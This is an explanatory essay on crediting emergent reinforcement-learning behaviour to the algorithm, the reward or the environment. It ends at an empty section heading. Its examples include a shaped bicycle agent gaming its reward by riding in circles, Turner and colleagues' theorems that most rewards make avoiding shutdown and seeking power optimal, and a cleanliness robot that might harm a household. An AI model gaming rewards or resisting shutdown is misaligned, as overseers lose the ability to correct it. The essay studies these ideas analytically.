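# Attributing emergent agent behaviour to the learning algorithm or to the reward designer

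## What does it mean to credit a behaviour to the learner or to the designer?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) applied this method to a simulated two-legged walker. Their formula scored mainly forward speed and had no term for leaving the ground, but the walker learned to jump over hurdles.

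Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind rewarded a walker for making progress along a course full of hurdles, and it learned to jump. Nobody had written a jump into the program, which is a reason to credit the training. But the researchers had chosen the course and the reward, which left the walker few other ways to score well. Researchers often call such behaviour emergent, meaning at least that nobody specified it directly, though people disagree about what more the word should require. The same question of credit arises with game programs that find unfamiliar moves and language models that act through software tools.

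### The training loop

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent, the program being trained, observes the current state of its surroundings and selects an action at each time step. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. The environment is everything people set up outside the policy, which for the walker includes its legs. Crediting "the agent" therefore means crediting a policy and the process that trained it, not the body on the screen.

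*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that the agent sees the whole state in a Markov decision process, the simplest mathematical model, but gets only an observation in the partially observable version. The paper also criticises the field for having standard models of the environment but none of the agent. This matters for assigning credit because one can write down exactly what people supplied on the environment's side, but there is no agreed account of the agent, which might deserve the rest of the credit.

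Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Suppose a walker earns one point for every step it keeps moving, and a hurdle twenty steps ahead will stop it for good unless it jumps. With γ at 0.99, the discounted total from the starting line is 100 points if the walker runs forever and about 18 if it stops at the hurdle, so failing to jump loses about 82% of the total. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 10 and 8.8, and failing to jump loses only about 12%. A person picks γ, and the lower value leaves the agent with much less to gain from adjusting its stride early, even though the reward per step is the same.

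The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the policy to raise the return. Heess and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, in which the policy gives each possible action a probability. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action, R, with a baseline b, an estimate of the return to expect from that state. It then shifts the network's parameters along the average of

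∇log π(a|s) × (R − b),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Actions that did better than expected become more probable, and the others less so. Nothing in this expression refers to legs or hurdles. On the other hand, it can only strengthen what the walker has already happened to do, and Heess and colleagues say that training requires the walker to clear an obstacle now and then by chance. On a course with nothing but very tall hurdles, it almost never would.

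Training also does not guarantee the highest possible return. Sutton and Barto write in their standard textbook, which Abel and colleagues quote, that the agent is always trying to increase its reward but need never reach the maximum. If training always reached the maximum, the environment, the reward and the discount factor would determine the behaviour, apart from ties, and the choice of algorithm would affect only how long training took. Because training can stop short of the maximum, the algorithm also influences which behaviour results.

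### Where people's choices enter

The walker shows how many decisions people make before and after training.

| Choice | What the researchers chose for the walker |
|---|---|
| Reward | Mainly forward speed, with a small deduction for effort at the joints and limits on the torso's height and angle |
| Physics and body | A simulated two-legged body that moves only in a flat plane, so it cannot topple sideways |
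| Permitted actions | Turning forces at six joints |
| Observations | Joint angles and speeds, plus the height of the ground at 50 points from 2 metres behind the body to 8 metres ahead |
| Starting states | A new course for each episode, within preset ranges |
| Episode endings | A fall, in the version on flat ground |
| Order of difficulty | Low and high hurdles mixed at random, or hurdles that rise gradually along the course |
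| Network structure | One part for signals from the body, another for the terrain |
| Learning algorithm | A version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy |
| Runs to show | "Representative" policies in still pictures, and highlights on video |

Some design choices that look routine matter when assigning credit. The walker was given the heights of the ground ahead, so it never had to learn to recognise hurdles by sight. In the researchers' own comparison, the two-part network learned much faster than a plain one. The choice of which runs to film matters most where results vary. Heess and colleagues report that the walker's skills appeared across seeds (the random starting numbers of training runs), so a film of one run is a fair sample. Their simulated humanoid varied a great deal from seed to seed, so a film of a good run is weaker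 evidence, though the video also includes some of the uglier gaits.

The reward can also contain more than a description of the task. Devidze's dissertation separates the reward that defines the task from an additional reward that a teacher designs to speed up learning. In one version, the teacher already knows the best policy and can convey much of it through the reward formula. In another method, the agent designs its own reward signals as it learns. This shifts some of the reward design from the designer to the learner, although the agent does it with another algorithm that a person wrote.

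It is generally hard to divide credit between learner and designer because people designed the learner too. Heess and colleagues set a target for how much each update should change the policy, rescaled the rewards by a running estimate of their spread, and in their benchmark tests searched coarsely over learning rates. Crediting the algorithm with the jump partly credits whoever made decisions like these. Whether the choices behind the reward or those behind the algorithm mattered is a separate question from what training added that none of these people had written down. It is also hard to separate the people who shaped the reward from those who shaped the algorithm. Heess and colleagues adapted their reward functions from earlier work, took refinements of the algorithm from John Schulman's public code, and ran everything in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose 2012 paper two of them had co-written.

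Credit does not divide into percentages, because a behaviour can depend on several ingredients together. Jumping, for example, requires a course that isn't flat, a reward for forward motion, and joints strong enough to lift the body off the ground, so it makes little sense to assign 60 per cent of the jump to the reward. A checkable claim states what happens to the behaviour when people change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

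### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The argument is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she allowed for novelty but attributed it to people, who would see mathematics in a new light as they arranged it to suit the engine. The engine would thus influence science indirectly.

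Ada Lovelace's Note E, in the text at Classics in the History of Psychology, describes the Analytical Engine's main object as computing numerical values for formulas "already known to us, or whose laws of formation are known to us". The second half of that phrase leaves room for results nobody has foreseen, since a person can know the law that generates a series without knowing its thousandth term.

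Alan Turing's reply relied on much the same gap. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked whether machines can think and counted Lovelace's remark among the objections. According to the study notes *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011), he took the objection to amount to a claim that machines cannot surprise us, and asked in return whether human beings have new thoughts either. Scrapbox's notes, *1.2 "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" 1950*, record his view that machines can surprise people who do not see at once what follows from the facts. This refutes the claim that machines never surprise anyone, but it does less to settle where the surprising behaviour came from, because surprise depends on what the observer foresaw. A designer who is astonished by the jump may not have thought through what the course required.

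In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He explained that a simple game program scores each possible move on factors such as pieces gained or lost and their mobility, using weights that a person has fixed. A learning program reviews the record of past games and looks for the weights that best match the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, IBM's learning program for checkers could beat the person who had programmed it.

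Wiener granted that the list of factors was rigid, and he found the originality in the tactics and the detailed weighting. He also reported that the program was clumsy in the end game, which he put down to its using the same strategy at every stage. His account therefore lets us divide credit fairly clearly, more so than in most modern cases. People supplied the factors and chose the single strategy that led to the poor end game, while training supplied the weights.

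Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that the intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer specified.

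The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late to intervene. Samuel used the word "derived" so broadly that a jump that follows from "move forward" belongs to the programmer, even if the programmer never imagined it. Wiener credited the machine with tactics that its makers had not foreseen. No experiment on the checkers program could have decided between them, because they agreed on what it did.

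Wiener's earlier view was closer to Samuel's. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 statement in which Wiener attributed the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will. Samuel still held in 1981 that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified", but he was judging how computers had turned out by then, which does not affect who should get the credit for a learned strategy.

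### Why the answer matters in practice

When a behaviour is unwanted, what to change depends on whether the fault is in the objective or the learner. Wiener imagined that someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The fault is in the objective, and a better learning algorithm would only produce the unsold bottles sooner. The checkers program had the right objective, winning, but a fault in its learner. Wiener suggested changing the learner so that it would search for a separate policy once few pieces remained.

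Heess and colleagues write that their humanoid tended to exploit slack in the task specification or get stuck in local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves although better ones exist. Either problem can produce a ridiculous gait, and the two gaits might look much alike on film, so it is not always obvious which problem one has. Slack in the specification calls for a different reward or a different rule for ending episodes. If the policy is stuck in a local optimum, changing the reward may do nothing, and it would make more sense to try another exploration method or start training on an easier course.

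Attribution also affects what people can expect from an algorithm in another setting. A laboratory that reads about an algorithm learning to jump may adopt it, supply its own terrain and reward, and find that its agent doesn't jump. Heess and colleagues suspect that the well-known fragility of such results comes partly from a kind of overfitting, in which training finds a solution that happens to work in one narrow setting. When they tested policies under conditions absent from training, such as altered friction and slopes, those trained on hurdles held up better in some cases than those trained on flat ground. Both groups had the same learning method and bodies, so the advantage most likely came from the terrain, which people had designed.

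## In what sense can a behaviour already be contained in a reward function?

Arthur Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Whether this is true of trained agents depends on what counts as going in. A designer can write a behaviour into the reward function by adding a term that rewards it. A behaviour that no term specifically rewards can still follow from the reward and the environment together, because it earns the highest return available in that environment. Or several behaviours may score well, and the algorithm, the starting point or chance determines which one the agent learns.

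Heess and colleagues' walker probably shows all three. The researchers wrote forward motion into the reward. The reward and the course together probably implied the jump, although nobody has worked out the best possible policy for that course. The exact way the legs swing over the hurdle may result only from how training went.

Each possibility calls for different evidence. Anyone can find a written-in behaviour by reading the formula. To show that a behaviour is implied, one has to know which policy is best in that environment, and one can't work that out from the formula alone. Retraining from different seeds helps to show whether the agent could as easily have learned to do something else.

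### A box in a corridor

In an invented example, an agent stands in a corridor with a goal at the far end and a loose box in the way. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and no other rewards or penalties. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on step n is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Walking round the box takes four steps and is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Pushing the box aside takes two steps and is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9.0. Pushing is therefore the best policy, though the reward function has no term for boxes.

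Changing one ingredient at a time gives the following results.

| Version of the corridor | Value of pushing | Value of walking round | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.00 | 7.29 | Push |
| Box bolted to the floor | Impossible | 7.29 | Walk round |
| Touching the box on step 1 costs 1 | 8.00 | 7.29 | Push |
| Touching the box on step 1 costs 2 | 7.00 | 7.29 | Walk round |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 9.90 | 9.70 | Push |
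| No discounting | 10.00 | 10.00 | Tie |

Bolting the box down stops the box-pushing without changing the reward function. The behaviour therefore followed from the reward, the loose box and the discount factor together, and it is inaccurate to say that it was in the reward. To prevent it through the reward alone, a designer would have to set a penalty of more than 1.71 for touching the box on the first step, because that is the difference in discounted return between the two routes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference shrinks to about 0.20, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

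Without discounting, the two routes earn the same return, so the reward no longer determines which one the agent learns. The same happens if the box is immovable and the agent can pass it on either side in four steps. Some training runs would probably produce an agent that goes left and others an agent that goes right, and the reward would not explain the difference.

An agent may also fail to learn box-pushing when it is still the best policy. Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the future reward from taking that action there. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and the agent always takes the action with the highest one, choosing at random only between ties. If it walks round the box often enough for that route's estimate to rise above 0 before it has ever pushed, it will never push. If every Q-value instead starts at 10, walking round lowers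 that route's estimate towards 7.29 while the estimate for pushing stays at 10, so the agent tries pushing. The two agents have the same reward and the same corridor, so only their starting estimates explain the difference in behaviour.

### Why an implied behaviour can still be a discovery

Abel and colleagues note that every Markov decision process has at least one best policy that involves no randomness, so a best behaviour exists before training starts. The learner can still deserve credit for finding it, much as mathematicians give credit for a proof even though the theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anybody has proved it. No learner could ever earn credit if the prior existence of a best behaviour were a reason to deny it.

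Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* describes a chess environment in which the reward is 0 until the game ends, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. This reward fits on one line, and together with the rules and the opponent's way of playing, it determines the best moves in every position, but nobody can tell what those moves are just by looking at it. In the corridor, a person can compare the two routes in a few seconds, so training has added very little. Nobody can compare the possible moves in chess that thoroughly by hand, so training that finds strong ones has added a lot. How much credit the learner deserves for an implied behaviour therefore depends on how hard the behaviour was to find.

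The comparison with mathematics is limited because training does not prove that the resulting policy is the best one. Someone who watches the agent push the box can see that pushing reaches the goal in two steps, but can't tell whether a better route exists. In a large environment, it is usually unknown whether the reward and the environment imply a learned behaviour or whether training merely stopped at that behaviour.

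### Riding in circles

A reward can also imply behaviour that its designer did not have in mind. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. An agent rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so they used reward shaping, adding reward terms that guide learning towards a solution. Their extra term rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but at first they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

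Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of states. Each step loses the agent 1 point and reaching the goal earns it 100, with no discounting. A designer then adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each pair of steps gains a point. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more points than it could by reaching the goal.

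The bicycle's reward had no term for circling, but the designers had unintentionally created an incentive to circle, and a better learning algorithm would most likely have found it sooner. It is less certain that circling was the best policy under that reward. Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, which Klassen quotes, shows only that the agent was rewarded for circling. It might have received more reward by doing something else.

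### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In the following year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this danger. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

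where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

The reason is that the extra terms cancel. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. If the episode stops at a final state, that state needs a potential of 0. The total therefore depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Klassen gives the fuller proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the best Q-values,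 and notes that the identity holds for any policy. A policy that falls slightly short of the best one therefore falls short by the same amount after shaping.

Suppose the designer of the corridor tries to coax the agent into walking round the box by giving the first square of the detour a potential of 5 and every other square 0. Stepping onto that square adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Stepping off it on the next step subtracts 5, which is 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so the detour is still worth 7.29 and pushing is still better. A flat bonus of 2 for entering the detour, with nothing subtracted later, would raise the detour to 9.29 and make it the best route. In Klassen's row of states, the potential-based version adds 3 for each step forward and subtracts 3 for each step back. These also cancel, so going back and forth only loses the 2 points of ordinary step penalties.

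Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form may change which policy is best if nothing more is known about the environment. Such a bonus might still be harmless in a particular corridor, as a flat bonus of 1 for the detour would be here, but the designer has to know the corridor to be sure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. Because such changes exist, nobody can work backwards from a behaviour to a single reward function that produced it. An agent that pushes the box might have a reward of 10 at the goal, or 20, or 10 plus any set of potentials.

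Potential-based shaping can still put much of the designer's knowledge into training. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a state is the highest return an agent can get from there. In the corridor, that is 9 at the start, 10 once the box is out of the way and 8.1 on the first square of the detour. With these potentials, the first push scores 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and the first step of the detour scores 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would now choose correctly. The designer has solved the problem and put the solution into the reward, but the theorem still holds because the best policy is the same as before. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the designer contributed nothing. How much designers contribute this way in practice depends on how well they guess the potentials.

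Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that the same knowledge could equally be put in the learner's initial Q-values. He compared two Q-learning agents. One received potential-based shaping rewards. The other received none, but its initial Q-values were higher by each state's potential, Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount. Their Q-values therefore differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values, as most of the usual ones do, gives both agents the same action probabilities.

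A person could enter the same potentials in the reward function or in the algorithm's starting values, and no one could tell which by observing the agent's behaviour. This makes it hard to divide credit between the reward designer and the learning algorithm, although a person supplied the potentials in either case.

Potentials affect how fast an agent learns, and a bad one can slow learning because it is equivalent to a bad initial guess at the Q-values. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal region. If the Q-values start below their optimal values, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. In principle the agent recovers from a bad potential, but training that stops after a fixed number of steps may end before it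 does. In that case, shaping has changed the behaviour people see, even though the optimal policy is the same.

### Behaviour that most reward functions would imply

In the corridor, the best behaviour depends on one particular goal, but some behaviours may be best for a wide range of goals. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others have suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to gain power whatever their goals, while sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have attributed this worry to people's habit of imagining machines as human. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied part of this dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions in a fixed environment are optimal under most possible reward functions.

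A fork in a path illustrates the argument. Going left leads to one place where the agent can stay forever, and going right leads to a choice between two such places. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three places, and the highest reward is on the right in four of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore go right under four of the six reward functions, although none of the six gives any reward for having a choice.

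The general proof relies on symmetry. Turner and colleagues require that the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, so that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If a reward function makes the smaller side strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger side strictly better. Each reward function that favours the smaller side has a partner that favours the larger side, so the smaller side can never have a majority. They define "most" by taking any reward function, listing all the ways of shuffling its values among the states, and counting how many of them make each action optimal.

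The paper also defines power as the average ability to achieve goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s under a given reward function R, and the average is taken over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

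The definition of an optimal policy does not require it to seek power, as a counterexample in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages the size of the returns, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which action has the higher return. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on its symmetry conditions and may fail where they do not hold.

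Under these conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to stay on if being switched off leads to a single state it can never leave and staying on gives access to many others. Shutdown is the example that matters most to Turner and colleagues, who illustrate it with Pac-Man. In one position, going left gets the player killed by a ghost at once, while other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

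These results are limited to environments that have finitely many states and that the agent observes fully. The Pac-Man and shutdown results concern agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Turner and colleagues have another result that covers every discount factor, but it requires closer symmetries, which they describe as hard to satisfy. The average-reward results describe where an agent ends up more than the route it takes. For example, a robot may pass through a spot where it could idle forever, even if it is unlikely to stay there.

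Counting shuffled rewards also gives them all equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. Almost all the ways of rearranging Pac-Man's score over its possible screens would produce rewards that no designer would write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but respond that it may still be hard to find one without bad incentives to seek power. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't prove it. A reward given only for being switched off is easy to write and makes shutdown optimal.

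The gap between optimal and trained policies is more serious when explaining an actual agent. The theorems describe policies that earn the highest possible return. The agent in the corridor whose Q-values began at 0 never found such a policy, even with only two routes to compare. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they outperform people. They expect their main conclusions to hold for learned policies because the field keeps trying to bring those policies closer to the optimum. Until someone shows that they do, the theorems give a reason to look for the tendency in trained agents but do not establish that they have it.

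If an agent learned to keep its options open in an environment of this kind, crediting or blaming its particular reward function would be misleading, since most others would have implied the same behaviour. The behaviour would come mainly from the layout of the environment, including the irreversibility of some actions. A researcher could check this by training agents in the same environment with several unrelated rewards. If the behaviour appeared under nearly all of them, changing the reward slightly would be a poor way to remove it.

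### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. This much broader thesis also relies on behaviour that an environment and a reward imply together. As Alexander quotes them, whatever abilities are "repeatedly demanded by its environment" must eventually appear in the behaviour of an agent that keeps improving its reward. They apply this to knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. No designer would need to write any of these into the reward, because a simple reward would require all of them in a rich enough environment.

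"Reward is enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. The paper argues that to maximise this reward, the robot must be able to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they are. It would also need language, to predict future mess from conversation, and social intelligence, to encourage children to make less of it.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. Designers have to add constraints to prevent this. He accepts that they could build these constraints into the reward or the kitchen, but says that it takes an intelligent person to do so. Somebody would have to check the constraints again whenever a child or pet joined the family. He also thinks it absurd to expect a robot to learn by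 trial and error that it must not kill.

Glukhov's objection is strong against the idea that one simple reward is enough to produce the behaviour people want. It is weaker against the claim about abilities, because a robot that got rid of a whole household would also need perception, memory and motor control. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The objection still holds for the question of credit, because if a kitchen robot turns out both capable and harmless, much of its harmlessness probably comes from constraints that people supplied, which the description "trained to maximise cleanliness" leaves out.

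It is also hard to know which abilities an environment demands. Alexander remarks, about a different task, that a clever enough agent may find a way around a step its designers thought necessary. For example, a kitchen robot would have little need to persuade children if it could lock the door. The cleanliness reward requires social intelligence only if the kitchen offers no easier solution, so a designer relying on that ability has to make sure there is no such shortcut.

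Glukhov goes further in crediting the environment in his economic example. He cites models of markets in which buyers and sellers post offers continuously and trade when their offers match. The simulated traders have almost no intelligence, yet the markets behave believably. He concludes that the complex results come more from the rules of the game than from the traders. This is a good argument against assuming that complex behaviour needs a sophisticated learner, but it does not clearly count against Silver and his co-authors, who also give the environment a large role.

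The thesis also risks being true by definition. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, and achieving a goal means collecting reward, then any agent that maximises reward is intelligent. The claim that an actual learning algorithm will find the abilities in a realistic amount of time could be false. Here Silver and his co-authors write of a "sufficiently powerful" agent, and whether the claim can be tested depends on what that phrase means. The agent that never pushes the box has the right reward and the right corridor. One can say that it wasn't powerful enough, but if every failure is explained that way, no experiment could count against the thesis. A testable version would have to name the algorithm and the amount of training in advance.

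Alexander's main objection is that people use intelligence to design learning algorithms, so if reward is enough for all of intelligence, it should be enough to produce an agent that designs good learning agents. He asks what environment would reward that. Rewarding an agent for every new agent it writes would encourage it to write many simple ones, so the designers would need some way to measure quality. Proving the thesis one ability at a time would also never end, because after an agent that can learn chess, one would need an agent that can design chess learners, then one that can design those designers, and so on.

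Alexander accepts that if people are reinforcement learning agents, the thesis is trivially true, because reward has already produced creatures that design learning algorithms. But he doubts that people are such agents. Silver and his co-authors count an agent's body as part of its environment, and a person's brain is part of the body, so it is unclear what is left to be the agent. Alexander also suggests that the human world may only approximate a reinforcement learning environment, as the universe only approximates Newton's physics. These doubts leave the thesis open, and he does not claim to have refuted it.

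### Goals that a reward function cannot express

All of this assumes that a reward function can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023, in a result that Abel and colleagues discuss, that a reward function can represent a goal, treated as a ranking of possible outcomes, if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which rules out goals that involve values such as happiness and justice if those have no common measure. Another, independence, rules out some ways of caring about risk.

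Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the completeness and independence axioms fail for living things. Against completeness, they argue that evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, and no single scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. Their argument against independence concerns an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death below a fixed limit.

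An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, that staying at home brings neither, and that the animal can tolerate an average risk of 1% a day. Its best policy is to forage on half the days, chosen at random. A reward that adds up food and subtracts a penalty k for each percentage point of risk can't single out this policy. A day's foraging scores 10 − 2k and a day at home scores 0. If k is below 5, foraging every day scores highest, and if k is above 5, never foraging does. If k is exactly 5, all policies score the same.

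Hamidi and Deacon point out that this limit is general. When the goal is to maximise expected total reward, there is always a best policy without randomness, so no reward of that kind can make random foraging the only best policy. A designer who wants random foraging has to impose the risk budget as a separate constraint. Without that constraint, an agent's reward might permit it to forage on half its days but would not require it to.

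## How much of learned locomotion came from the reward, the body and the terrain?

Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies: the walker that learned to jump hurdles, a quadruped with eight driven joints, and a humanoid with 21. The quadruped and humanoid can move sideways as well as forwards. The randomly generated courses included hurdles, gaps, uneven ground, slalom walls to go round, and platforms that hover above the ground. By the end of training, the walker cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself and crouched under platforms, and the other two turned left and right between the walls.

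Heess and colleagues claim that their agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn from a simple reward for forward progress, "without explicit reward-based guidance". Readers can check much of this claim because the appendix gives the reward formula for each body.

### The three formulas

The walker's reward at each step is

r = 10vₓ + 0.5n_z − |Δh − 1.2| − 10·I[Δh < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖².

Here vₓ is the forward speed, and n_z is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down. Δh is the height of the torso above the feet, and the third term reduces the reward as this height moves away from 1.2 metres. I[Δh < 0.3] is 1 when Δh is below 0.3 metres and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises effort, and the penalty grows with the square of the forces at the joints.

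Since all the terms add up to one number, each posture has a price in forward speed.

| Change in the walker's posture | Reward lost per step | Forward speed worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the torso from 1.2 m to 0.8 m | 0.4 | 0.04 m/s |
| Tipping the torso from upright to horizontal | 0.5 | 0.05 m/s |
| Turning the torso upside down | 1.0 | 0.10 m/s |
| Lowering the torso from 1.2 m to 0.2 m | 11.0 | 1.10 m/s |

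The walker therefore learned to crouch even though the posture term made crouching slightly worse than standing tall. If it passes under a platform at 2 metres per second with its torso at 0.8 metres, it earns 20 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 20.1 per step before the effort penalty, compared with 0.5 if it stops upright in front of the platform. No term in the formula rewards crouching itself, so it was the platform that made crouching worthwhile. Jumping had no direct reward either. The height term measures the torso against the feet, so it doesn't penalise leaving the ground, although it does penalise tucking the legs up to clear a hurdle.

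The claim is weaker for running upright. The reward formula includes terms for torso height and for keeping the torso upright. Heess and colleagues did not test the walker without these terms, so it is unknown how much the terms affected the gait.

The quadruped's reward is

r = vₓ + 0.05n_z − 0.01‖u‖².

The quadruped's reward formula is the walker's divided by ten, without the two terms for torso height. Dividing a reward by a constant does not change which policy is best, so the two formulas reward the same behaviour apart from torso height. The main text also mentions a penalty for leaving the centre of the track, but the quadruped's printed formula has no such term.

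The humanoid's reward does have one:

r = min(vₓ, v_max) − 0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02.

The first term stops growing once the humanoid reaches v_max, usually 4 metres per second. The second is a small penalty on horizontal speed in any direction, where v_y is the sideways speed. The variable y is the distance from the centre line, and the final 0.02 is a bonus for every step before the episode ends.

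To get past slalom walls, the humanoid has to leave the centre line. Being 2 metres to one side reduces the reward by 0.05 × 2² = 0.2 per step. A humanoid running at 3 metres per second at that distance still earns 3 − 0.045 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 2.775 before the penalty for effort, while one that stands on the centre line facing a wall earns 0.02. As with crouching, the obstacle made the penalised behaviour worthwhile. The penalty may also have helped the humanoid learn to return to the centre after each wall, because returning slightly increases the reward.

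The best evidence for the role of terrain is that Heess and colleagues kept each body's reward the same on every course. The same walker jumped where there were hurdles and crouched where there were platforms, so a difference in reward cannot explain the difference in behaviour. They say they did not carefully tune the reward formulas they borrowed, but earlier researchers had presumably done some tuning, and Heess and colleagues benefited from it.

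### What the formulas leave out

The humanoid's reward included no term for an upright torso, but the rules for ending episodes had a similar effect. In one version, an episode ended when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. A humanoid that crawled would have lost all its future reward at once, a much greater loss than the bonus of 0.02 per step. Someone who read only the reward formula might conclude that the humanoid had discovered that walking upright was the best way to move.

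The quadruped and the humanoid also received a map of terrain heights reaching 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to each side, and signals from contact sensors on their feet and legs. Like the walker, they had a two-part network. Ordering the obstacles by difficulty seems to have helped too. In one comparison, a walker whose hurdles rose gradually along the course improved faster than one that met high and low hurdles in random order, although the published curves show only one representative policy for each.

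Heess and colleagues write that results for the humanoid tend to be sensitive to the algorithm, the way it explores, the reward function, the rule for ending episodes and the network's initial weights. Some runs with different seeds differed in both movement and score, which suggests that the weaker ones were stuck in local optima. Others moved differently but scored about the same, so the reward and the terrain did not determine the gait. The researchers obtained several good humanoids for each terrain, judging them partly by how pleasing the gaits looked, so human taste affected which gaits readers saw.

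### The same reward on different bodies

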